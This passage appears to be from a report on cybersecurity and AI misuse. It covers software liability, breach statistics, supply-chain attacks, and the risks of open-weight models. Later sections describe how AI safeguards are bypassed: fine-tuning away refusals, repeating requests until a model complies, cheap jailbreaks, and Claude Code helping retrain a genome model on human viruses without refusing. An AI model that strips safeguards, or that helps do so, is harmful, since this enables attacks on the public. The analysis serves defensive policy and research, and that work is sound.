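Most of the act's other duties start on December 11, 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers will have to design products securely, ship them with secure settings and repair vulnerabilities for years after the sale. The worst violations of the act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines go to governments, so the act doesn't directly compensate victims.

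The Product Liability Directive lets victims claim damages if they show that a product was defective and caused the harm, without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The new version covers software and AI, as Inside Privacy reports, and applies to products that go on sale after December 8, 2026. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

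Each country has to write the directive into its own law by December 9. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no visible progress. National versions will differ. Finland, for example, does not let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale.

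The directive lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, and a licence cannot exclude those claims. It does not cover a business's lost income. If the camera company had to pay its customers their full $500,000, shipping the flaw would still be $1.2 million cheaper than fixing it, because the websites' $10 million in losses falls outside the directive. The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to change the company's decision, since it requires secure default settings whether or not anyone sues.

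### The case against liability

Compliance costs weigh most on small companies. A developer quoted in *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026) complains that he must provide at least five years of free security updates for each version, which he reads as restarting whenever someone buys a copy of that version. Microsoft can spread such costs over a billion users, but a programmer who sells a $10 app to 2,000 people cannot, so some useful products will disappear or never come out.

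Liability could harm free software most. Stenberg and his colleagues give curl away, and they would have to stop if they had to pay for the damage its flaws cause. Both the 2023 American plan and the European directive therefore spare people who develop free software outside any business. A carmaker that builds curl into a car is still responsible for the car, so it has a reason to help pay for curl's maintenance.

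Deciding how careful a vendor must be is harder. Every large program has flaws, so a break-in does not prove negligence. Ross Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, and has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, but his own assumptions imply the lower figures.) A court could not reasonably punish this defender for missing that bug.

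A safe harbor avoids the problem by making liability depend on a company's process rather than the result. According to Cybersecurity Dive, IBM has argued for such protection, citing laws in Utah and Ohio that shield companies with good security practices, and warned that without it the law risks "revictimizing the victim". But companies may produce paperwork just to satisfy the rule, as manufacturers did for the Orange Book.

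These objections are strong against liability for every flaw, but weak when the flaw is obvious. It is clear even without a theory of reasonable care that a million cameras should not share a password, and Britain has banned the practice since April 2024. Vendors also can't be held responsible for everything their customers do. WannaCry's victims, for instance, had not installed a patch that Microsoft had already released.

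### Who pays when someone misuses an AI model

An AI developer is in much the same position as the camera company. Classifiers and monitoring cost money and annoy paying customers, while the victim of a cyberattack that a model helped prepare may never have dealt with the developer. The victim can try to sue for negligence, but would have to show that the developer was careless and that the model's help made a difference, and most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. A jailbreak alone would not prove carelessness, since GPT-5.6 still had universal jailbreaks after OpenAI's long search for them.

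Developers do bear some costs already. The suspension of Fable 5 deprived Anthropic of almost three weeks of sales, and that had nothing to do with liability. The main laws at the end of 2026 add rather little for a victim:

| Law | What it imposes on an AI developer | What a victim of misuse can claim |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, partly in force | Duties to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines | Nothing directly |
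| EU Product Liability Directive | Damages for defective products, without proof of fault | Compensation for individuals, if a court finds the model defective |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security duties for connected products, with fines | Nothing directly |
| California's frontier AI law, in effect from January 2026 | Published safety plans and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Nothing directly |
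| US state negligence law | Damages for carelessness | Compensation, if the victim can prove fault and causation |

The directive could be the most important of these for victims, but no court has yet decided whether a model is defective because a criminal used prompts to get past its safeguards. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens wanted liability rules for AI and the center-right replied that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act lets regulators penalize developers, but it doesn't compensate victims such as a hospital whose files a criminal encrypted.

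After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Liability is easier to assign for these attacks than for misuse because no criminal customer is involved.

### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it could actually pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. It prevents an expected loss of

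0.0005 × $1 trillion = $500 million a year,

so it is well worth buying. But if the company has only $20 billion, it goes bankrupt at that point however large the damage is. The safeguard then saves the company an expected

0.0005 × $20 billion = $10 million a year,

and a company that cared only about money would not spend $100 million on it. Raising the damages from $1 trillion to $10 trillion would make no difference to that decision. The richest AI companies could pay far more than $20 billion, so liability works better on them than on a small developer with an equally dangerous model. Deaths on the scale of an epidemic could exceed what any company has.

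Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because an insurer can demand safeguards before it sells a policy, but insurers limit their payouts. The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy considered federal support for the insurance market after a catastrophic cyberattack. Such support would help victims, but it would move the cost to taxpayers and give companies less reason to be careful unless the government attached conditions.

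A regulator can instead penalize a company for lacking the safeguard, without waiting for a disaster. A fine of $150 million a year would be enough in this example, and the company could pay it. But the regulator has to know which safeguards to require, and that is much less settled for AI than in the shared password case. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly avoids the question by regulating how a company organizes its work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must decide who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks that the controls work, and must give those people enough money, staff and computing power. A company could do all this and still have a weak classifier, but it would know who was responsible for fixing it.

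## How much safer computers became, and which attackers still succeed

Companies and governments spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computer security, but only a tiny fraction of that on measuring whether it works. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, tried to judge the results from statistics that security companies already publish. They looked at threat (whether attackers have to work harder), vulnerability (whether software has fewer and less serious flaws) and consequence (whether attacks do less harm). For each, they listed what people should see if defenders are gaining the advantage, and compared that with the data.

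### Harder attacks, better software, more harm

Attackers seem to be working harder. After 2021 they moved from easier methods to more difficult ones, and breaches that depended on tricking a person fell by about a quarter. Victims also found intruders much sooner than in 2011. The shift to more difficult methods was only partial, because stolen login details were still the most common way in.

Software improved too, and the drop in Android's memory errors is only one example. Veracode, a company that scans programs for flaws, checks them against a standard list of the most serious risks to web applications. The share of programs with none of the flaws on that list rose from 23% in 2010 to 32% in 2020 and 52% in 2025. But the harm from attacks grew, as the last four rows of the table show. Those rows come from Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which uses a database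 of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Programs free of the listed flaws | 32% (2020) | 52% (2025) |
| Median time to fix serious flaws found by hired testers | 112 days (2017) | 37 days (2024) |
| Reported incidents per quarter | About 450 (2008) | About 3,000 (2024) |
| Chance that a typical firm has an incident within a year | 2.5% (2008) | 9.3% (2024) |
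| Median loss per incident, in 2024 dollars | $190,000 (2008) | $2.9 million (2024) |
| Median loss as a share of the firm's revenue | 0.08% (2008) | 0.65% (2024) |

Veracode's customers pay to have their programs scanned, so they probably take more care than most. The list of risks also changed in 2021, which may make the two percentages less comparable. But Cobalt, which tests its customers' systems by having people attack them, also found that serious flaws fell by about half as a share of its findings. The two companies use different methods, so the improvement is probably real.

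Cyentia attributes much of the early growth in reported incidents to laws that made companies disclose breaches. Those laws cannot explain why the median loss rose 15-fold, because they mostly brought to light small cases, which pull the median down. Ransomware is a better explanation, since the median loss from a ransomware attack rose from about $156,000 to $3.2 million. Breaking in had become harder, but extortion made each successful break-in worth much more to the criminal. Retailers' median loss, by contrast, fell from $6.5 million to about $142,000. Cyentia suspects that chip cards and the card industry's security rules left thieves with less to steal.

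The number of internet users also grew, from about 1.6 billion in 2008 to about 5.5 billion in 2024, so reported incidents per user only about doubled. Each user now does more online, from banking to seeing a doctor, and the harm per transaction may well have fallen. Nobody has a measure for computing as good as deaths per mile driven is for road safety. Healey and Jain hope that damage will one day fall while computer use grows, as carbon emissions have in some growing economies.

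The gains went mainly to the largest companies. Those with more than $100 billion in revenue became about a third less likely to have a security incident in a given year (half, according to Cyentia's own summary), while the risk for firms below $100 million more than doubled. Cyentia's data don't show why, but large security budgets are an obvious possible reason.

Security has therefore improved in the best products and at organizations with enough money and staff to use them well, but a typical firm is almost four times as likely to have an incident as it was in 2008. The firm would presumably be even worse off with 2008 software, so the protections have not necessarily failed, but they have helped much less than one would expect from the figures for software alone.

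### What faster exploitation means

The time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. Healey and Jain thought this might be good news, since attackers have to hurry when customers install patches quickly. But it could also mean that attackers have become faster while customers have not. *Is Defense Winning?* (Healey, Jain and Dab, 2024), an earlier presentation of the project, warned that many of the project's indicators are ambiguous on their own. To choose between the two explanations, one has to know whether customers were patching faster.

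Repairs of flaws known to be under attack became faster from 2022 to 2023 and again from 2023 to 2024, but in 2025 they slowed to about the 2023 pace. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records of flaws on CISA's list of those known to be under attack, where each record is one flaw on one system. In 2025, 35% of the affected systems still had a flaw four weeks after it joined the list, compared with 27% the year before.

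Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells patch-management tools, so it benefits from alarming numbers. But the telecom company Verizon, which used Qualys's data in its annual study of breaches, also found that patching had worsened across more than 13,000 organizations. CyberScoop reports that these organizations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38%, and that the median time for a complete fix had risen from 32 days to 43.

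Defenders closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number of cases grew by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million.

Exploits also became the most common way into a network. They began 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Exploiting flaws has probably become the easier option, since organizations leave three-quarters of the most urgent flaws at least partly unfixed. That is more likely than the explanation implied by Healey and Jain's list, which would count the shift as progress because attackers who can no longer log in with stolen passwords have to exploit flaws instead.

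The 2026 reports therefore favor the pessimistic reading, at least for 2025. Defenders were already falling behind before AI made exploits easier to develop, so AI was probably not the main cause. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted bug hunting, and Kutscher blames the vast majority of 2025 intrusions on ordinary human and organizational failures.

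### Trusted updates

Patching works only if customers can trust the patches. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service exploited that trust through SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software manages large computer networks. The spies broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added a backdoor to an update before the company signed it. Customers' machines checked the signature, which was genuine, and installed the update. About 18,000 customers received the backdoor, and the spies used it to go further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

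The signature showed that the update came from SolarWinds, but not that SolarWinds knew what was in it. That December, the security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the attack after its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to log in to an employee's account without the employee's knowledge. By then the backdoor had been circulating for about nine months.

Russian military intelligence had already used a hijacked update for sabotage in June 2017, when it put malware called NotPetya into an update of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya spread by itself through companies around the world within hours and scrambled their files beyond recovery. Victims discovered it when their computers stopped working. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

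Criminals now attack the same way. The most damaging supply-chain attack of 2026 was probably the one that began in March with Trivy, a free tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* describes how TeamPCP, a group motivated by money, planted malicious code in Trivy. LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to more than 100 AI models, used Trivy in its automated processes. The compromised scanner gained administrator privileges and installed a program that stole passwords and cloud account keys.

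The layer that failed here was a security tool, which had broad access because people trusted it. The scale of the theft became clear only in August, when the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock examined the stolen data. It included credentials from more than 2,500 organizations, among them Cisco, Samsung and the London Stock Exchange Group. Some of the keys still worked almost five months after the theft.

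Another candidate for the worst attack of the year is a self-spreading program that infected npm, the main public library of JavaScript components, in August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) describes its possible reach, but the number of victims could be far smaller than the number of installs, since one company may download the same component thousands of times.

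Newer safeguards for updates have the same weakness as SolarWinds' signature. Some build systems attach to each component a signed record of where and how they built it. In May, TeamPCP hijacked the build system of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools, and published 84 malicious files within six minutes. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the attack produced the first malicious npm components with valid records. The records were accurate because TanStack's own system had built the files.

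A second person's approval can fail too if the attacker controls both accounts. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October, hackers used stolen access tokens to both submit and approve malicious versions of LiteLLM. The following month, *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) described an attacker who took over a security product's update system and reached nearly 3,000 servers. This attack resembled SolarWinds on a smaller scale, and apparently didn't require an intelligence service's resources.

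### A patient insider

xz is a free program for compressing data, and for years a single volunteer looked after it. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. Other accounts, which were probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a hidden backdoor.

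Some Linux systems load part of xz into OpenSSH's privileged process. On those systems, the xz backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in. Privilege separation would not have helped, because the malicious code was already in the privileged process. Code review failed because the attacker was one of the people in charge of it and had disguised the malicious code as test data.

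Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by chance that March. Logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, and Freund traced the delay to xz. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux. If it had run a little faster, it might well have reached a huge number of servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan is, but the more than two years of preparation suggest an employer that plans years ahead.

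### Phones and telephone networks

Governments that cannot develop their own phone exploits can buy access from spyware companies. In 2021, customers of the Israeli company NSO Group were breaking into iPhones by sending a message that the owner did not have to open. Apple had recently built a sandbox for incoming messages, but the phone still processed some images outside it, so the attackers disguised a PDF as an image to exploit a flaw in an old decoder there. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, discovered the exploit while examining a Saudi activist's phone, and Apple patched the flaw.

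Phone makers have made such attacks harder since then. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. Some of that year's phone exploits needed three or more flaws. One Android chain combined flaws in Chrome's renderer, graphics software and a kernel driver. The browser sandbox escapes that Google examined that year all went through the operating system or the hardware, rather than a general weakness in the browser's own sandbox.

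But buyers kept paying for zero-days. Google linked 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to a type of attacker. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that 18 were linked to spyware companies and their customers and 15 to government espionage groups. It was the first year in which spyware companies and their customers accounted for more than government espionage groups.

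Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to Chinese intelligence, used much less sophisticated methods. By the end of 2024 it had broken into at least nine American telecom companies. It collected records of who had called whom, listened to some politicians' calls and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. It relied heavily on stolen passwords and on old network equipment flaws for which patches existed. At one company, a single administrator account gave access to more than 100,000 routers.

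The failures were in patching and access control. Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, said the agency's analysts had first spotted the group on government networks, and that this helped investigators uncover the wider campaign.

### Which attackers a higher price stops

Ordinary commercial security makes attacks more expensive. A criminal who expects to make $50,000 from a victim won't spend $5 million on a phone exploit, but an intelligence agency that badly wants a minister's messages and has the money still can.

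Well-funded attackers still prefer cheap methods when they work, as Salt Typhoon did. Browsers' share of zero-days fell below 10% as they became harder to exploit, although Charrier and colleagues caution that attackers have also become better at hiding. Business software and equipment accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days, a record. About half of those 43 were in security and networking products, often because of basic mistakes such as failing to check input.

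Attackers can also spread the cost of an attack over many victims. If someone uses a $5 million exploit on 500 phones before anyone discovers it, the cost is $10,000 per phone. Spyware companies do this by selling to many governments, and TeamPCP did it by putting malicious code in a tool that other people then installed. This lets attackers with modest budgets reach companies they could never afford to attack one at a time. AI also lowers the upfront cost. Claude Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

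People who misuse AI models also have very different budgets. A scammer wants quick money and may switch to another crime if a safeguard takes a few days to get around. An intelligence agency can hire experts to find jailbreaks, buy accounts in bulk or have a model trained for its own purposes, so safeguards on a commercial model will at most slow it down.

A small group that wants to kill large numbers of people is harder to classify. It probably has little money and expertise, so an AI model's help would matter to it, and safeguards could stop it by making the attack hard enough. But it isn't seeking a profit, so making the attack unprofitable won't deter it. The safeguards have to make the attack require more money or expertise than the group has. Such a group may also be as patient as Jia Tan, since patience takes little of either. Some groups are also well funded and skilled. Aum Shinrikyo,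 the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars.

Misusers also don't have to find their own jailbreak. The owner of a phone exploit worth millions keeps it secret, but someone who finds a jailbreak for fun may post it online, where anyone can copy it for free until the developer blocks it. Even if none has been published, finding one can take an expert as little as six hours, as it did with GPT-5.5, and far more people can afford to hire an expert for six hours than to buy a $5 million exploit.

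## Systems that cannot be patched, from embedded devices to open-weight models

Patching works only if a system's maker can still change it after release. Makers of many devices can't, so owners have had to protect the devices in other ways. Developers of open-weight AI models likewise can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

### How a device ends up without fixes

The cheapest devices often have no practical way to receive an update. In August 2016 a program called Mirai began taking over such devices, including internet cameras, video recorders and home routers. It searched the internet for devices that accepted remote logins and tried about 60 pairs of factory user names and passwords. Each hijacked device then searched for others, and the network, called a botnet, had about 600,000 devices at its peak. That October, attackers used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that helped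 browsers find websites, with traffic, and many Americans could not reach Twitter or Netflix for hours.

Many owners could not have prevented the Mirai malware from infecting their devices. The Chinese manufacturer Xiongmai had built a fixed password into the software of some devices, and changing the password on the settings page did not affect it. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but another infected machine could reinfect the device within minutes.

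Other devices stop getting updates because the vendor has gone out of business or ended support. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a botnet of hundreds of routers, mostly old Cisco and Netgear models past the end of support. Chinese state hackers had used them to hide attacks on American infrastructure. With a court's permission, the FBI remotely deleted the malware and blocked it from reconnecting. Restarting a router removed the block, and the original flaws remained.

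Some code is part of the hardware. When an iPhone starts, its first instructions come from read-only memory inside the main chip. They check Apple's signature on the next piece of software, so everything that runs later depends on them. In September 2019 the researcher axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a use-after-free error in this code. It works on models from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, and Apple could fix the error only in new chips. Other protections limited the damage. An attacker must connect a cable to the phone, a restart undoes the attack, and on most of these models the exploit does not reveal the passcode that protects the owner's files.

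Certification can also hinder patching. A manufacturer tests a medical scanner with one version of its software, and a hospital that installs a patch on its own may lose the manufacturer's support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that manufacturers can usually release a patch that only improves security without a new review. They still have to test it, and may not do so for a scanner they stopped selling ten years ago.

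### Isolation, filtering and replacement

In July 2015 the FDA urged hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump because someone on the hospital's network could change the dose a patient received. Hospira had already discontinued the pump. The FDA recommended switching to another model and, in the meantime, disconnecting the Symbiq from the network. But the pumps received their lists of safe doses over that network, so once they were disconnected, staff had to update each one by hand, which the FDA warned was laborious and prone to error. Hospitals accepted the risk of entry errors to prevent an attack that had been demonstrated but not reported in practice.

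Isolation can also fail. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on USB sticks.

A filter in front of a device can drop traffic that looks like a known attack without help from the device's maker, but it has to recognize the attack in every disguise. In December 2021, many companies used filters to gain time while they patched Log4j, a widely used logging program. Attackers got past some filters by splitting up the command the filters looked for, which Log4j then put back together. A classifier in front of an AI model has the same difficulty with disguised requests.

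Some of the best evidence on isolation comes from an experiment on Mirai infections, published in 2019 by researchers at Delft University of Technology and elsewhere. A Dutch internet provider cut some infected customers off from most of the internet until they dealt with the problem, and 92% of those infections were gone within two weeks. Emailing customers without cutting them off made no measurable difference. In the groups that received no warning, 58–74% of infections disappeared anyway, so the quarantine accounts for only part of the 92%.

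Replacing the device is the only complete fix, but owners are slow to do it because a vulnerable router still works well. Replacement did eventually reduce the danger from checkm8, since Apple stopped selling the last affected iPhone in 2020.

### What a developer gives up by releasing a model

According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), releasing a dangerous model's weights creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer permanently loses the controls it would have over a hosted model.

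A developer can publish a content filter along with the weights, but a user can leave it out. Refusal training is part of the model itself, so removing it takes slightly more work. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. If the examples pair harmful questions with helpful answers, the model starts answering such questions again, because refusal training left the underlying knowledge in place. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current fine-tuning methods meant to resist such removal.

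A single number is a poor measure of how much easier this makes an attack. FAR.AI, which published the December 2025 talk by Davies of AISI, says in its summary that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than hosted ones. Davies gave no such figure in the talk and said only that there had been "much, much less progress" when attackers can change the weights. Even an accurate ratio of attack times would understate the difference, because a jailbreak on a hosted model may soon stop working, whereas a copy stripped of its safeguards stays that way, and its owner can share it with people who don't know how to fine-tune a model.

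Users can sometimes get past a model's refusals without changing its weights. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply.

### How far open models trail

The best hosted models are still ahead of open-weight models, so the safeguards on them matter for as long as the lead lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score. Barry does something similar for hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from Epoch AI. The table combines their results with AISI's tests.

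| Date | What the comparison measured | Best open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December 2026 | General ability, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

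These lags grow until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. The lags also include only public models, and a company may have had an equally capable private model earlier.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3, whose weights were about to be released, could not run its own code through any of them, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 on average. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies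 on its own if someone gave it a way in, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

AISI regards the lag of four to seven months as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities are available without safeguards. That is not much time, given that the median organization in the Moody's study took 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. For a router that will never get a patch, the extra time helps only if the owner uses it to isolate or replace the device.

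### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer that cannot protect a model after release can try to train one that never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Their filter had two stages. The first looked for terms from a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 papers and other documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of the training documents passed this stage and weren't checked further. Documents with at least two blocked terms went to the second stage, a small classifier that judged whether they were about dangerous biology or were ordinary material, such as a textbook chapter on bacteria. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers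 also trained a model with a stricter filter, which skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist had caught, about 8–9% of the total.

The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions chosen as harmless stand-ins for knowledge about biological weapons, and their other abilities did not measurably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, while earlier defenses had failed within several hundred steps.

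The filter does not stop a model from using information supplied later, such as a virology paper that a user pastes in or a search tool finds. A second technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a weaker effect when they filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut the model's margin above random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, and the model kept its useful abilities. For example, if guessing scores 25% and the unfiltered model scores 55%, the filtered model would score about 45%.

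### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attack of ten thousand training steps on a *Deep Ignorance* model takes about 10 hours on a single high-end processor and costs only $50. The attacker also needs suitable text and the skill to run the training.

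Their own experiment, in which several AISI researchers took part, used protein language models. These learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences, and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights. The team trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and tested them on viral and other proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and barely changed their performance on the rest. The effect was larger in larger models.

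The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered models at predicting viral sequences. The dollar figures below for the two smaller models are based on the same assumptions as the researchers' own for the largest.

| Parameters | Cost of undoing the filter |
|---|---|
| 150 million | About $1 |
| 650 million | About $15 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 |

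In October 2026, AISI summed up the filter as effective and selective but not necessarily durable. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of undoing it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. As a very rough guess, if the cost rose in proportion to size from the top figure, it would be about $26,000 for a model with a trillion parameters. That would deter many individuals, but Aum Shinrikyo could easily have paid it.

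The filter's effect was also uneven. Most of the drop in performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions about mutations in the influenza family hardly got worse. All these tests measure how well a model handles viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert such scores into a risk of harm. More encouragingly, the models needed data from a particular viral family to perform well on that family, so restricting access to the most dangerous data could work where the filter alone does not. This would help less with language models, whose training text is spread across the internet.

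Maiwald and colleagues also describe a method that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part before release and keep the complete model for vetted users. AISI recommends that auditors try to undo any such safeguard before release, because tests that only send prompts cannot reveal what a modified copy could do.

### How old devices and released models age

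A router that its manufacturer has stopped updating becomes easier to attack every year, although nothing in it changes. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered. Firefox users are exposed to such an exploit for a few weeks, until they receive the fix, but if someone builds one for the router, its owner is exposed for as long as it is in use.

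A released model also stays the same, but it is the attacker's tool, and its targets can improve. If software makers fix the flaws that a 2026 model can find, that model should be a rather poor tool for hacking up-to-date computers in 2030. Help with biological weapons would lose its value much more slowly, because the human body can't be patched like software.

Meanwhile, people build better software around the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best software for helping a model use tools and work through long tasks raised success rates on a programming test by almost 40% over a minimal setup. That advantage later shrank, but anyone can still add new software to an old model.

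Other AI models can also help remove an open-weight model's safeguards. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a test with Evo 2, an open genome model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Someone with no expertise in biology used Claude Code to train Evo 2 on those viruses in a single weekend. Claude Code never refused, although it runs on a hosted model with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. GovAI considers the actual danger most likely low, because other public models already outperform Evo 2.

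The substitutes for patching also work much less well for models. A hospital can disconnect a pump, but nobody can isolate a model that runs on a criminal's own computer. Replacing a router removes the danger, whereas a developer that publishes a safer version of a model cannot make criminals switch to it. Taking down the download page slows the spread but does not affect existing copies. Defenders can still use the preparation time to protect the likely targets.

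### The case for releasing weights

Many people have good reasons to want a model they can run themselves. A hospital can use one to analyze its network logs without sending them to an AI company. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a small company testing its own defenses would pay similar prices. And nobody can switch off a downloaded model for every customer at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

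Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study the filtering. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone without a signal. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

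Supporters also argue that warnings about open models have been exaggerated. In the autumn of 2026 Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter, wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of serious harm. A wave of critical vulnerability reports that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

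A month without visible harm is weak evidence, because the typical espionage case Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 122 days. But Lambert is right that a criminal with the Firefox exploits would still have to lure people to a hostile website.

The danger of a release also depends on what is already available. Most releases, including the cassava app and the Māori speech models, add very little risk because their models are weaker than existing open ones in every dangerous field. The decision is difficult for the few models that would be the first to make a dangerous ability freely available. Their developers can start with hosted access, test what a fine-tuned copy could do, and release the weights later if the results are reassuring.

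## How hard layered AI safeguards are to break

Someone with a downloaded copy of a model can remove its safeguards, but an attacker who wants to misuse a hosted model has to get past all of them. Testers measure how hard this is by the hours of expert work it takes, the share of attempts that succeed, or the cost in dollars. The best-protected models have become much harder to break since 2024, but skilled testers still break them, and some other models have almost no working protection.

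### How Anthropic trains a safeguard classifier

In January 2025 Anthropic published a method called Constitutional Classifiers. It starts with a "constitution", a list of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals.

AI models then write most of the training examples:

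1. A model without refusal training writes requests that fall on both sides of the rules, and answers to them.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples and applies known jailbreaks to some of them, so that the classifier sees the same request in many forms.
3. Another model invents new attacks, which Anthropic adds to the examples.
4. Anthropic mixes in ordinary harmless requests, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block every mention of a chemical.

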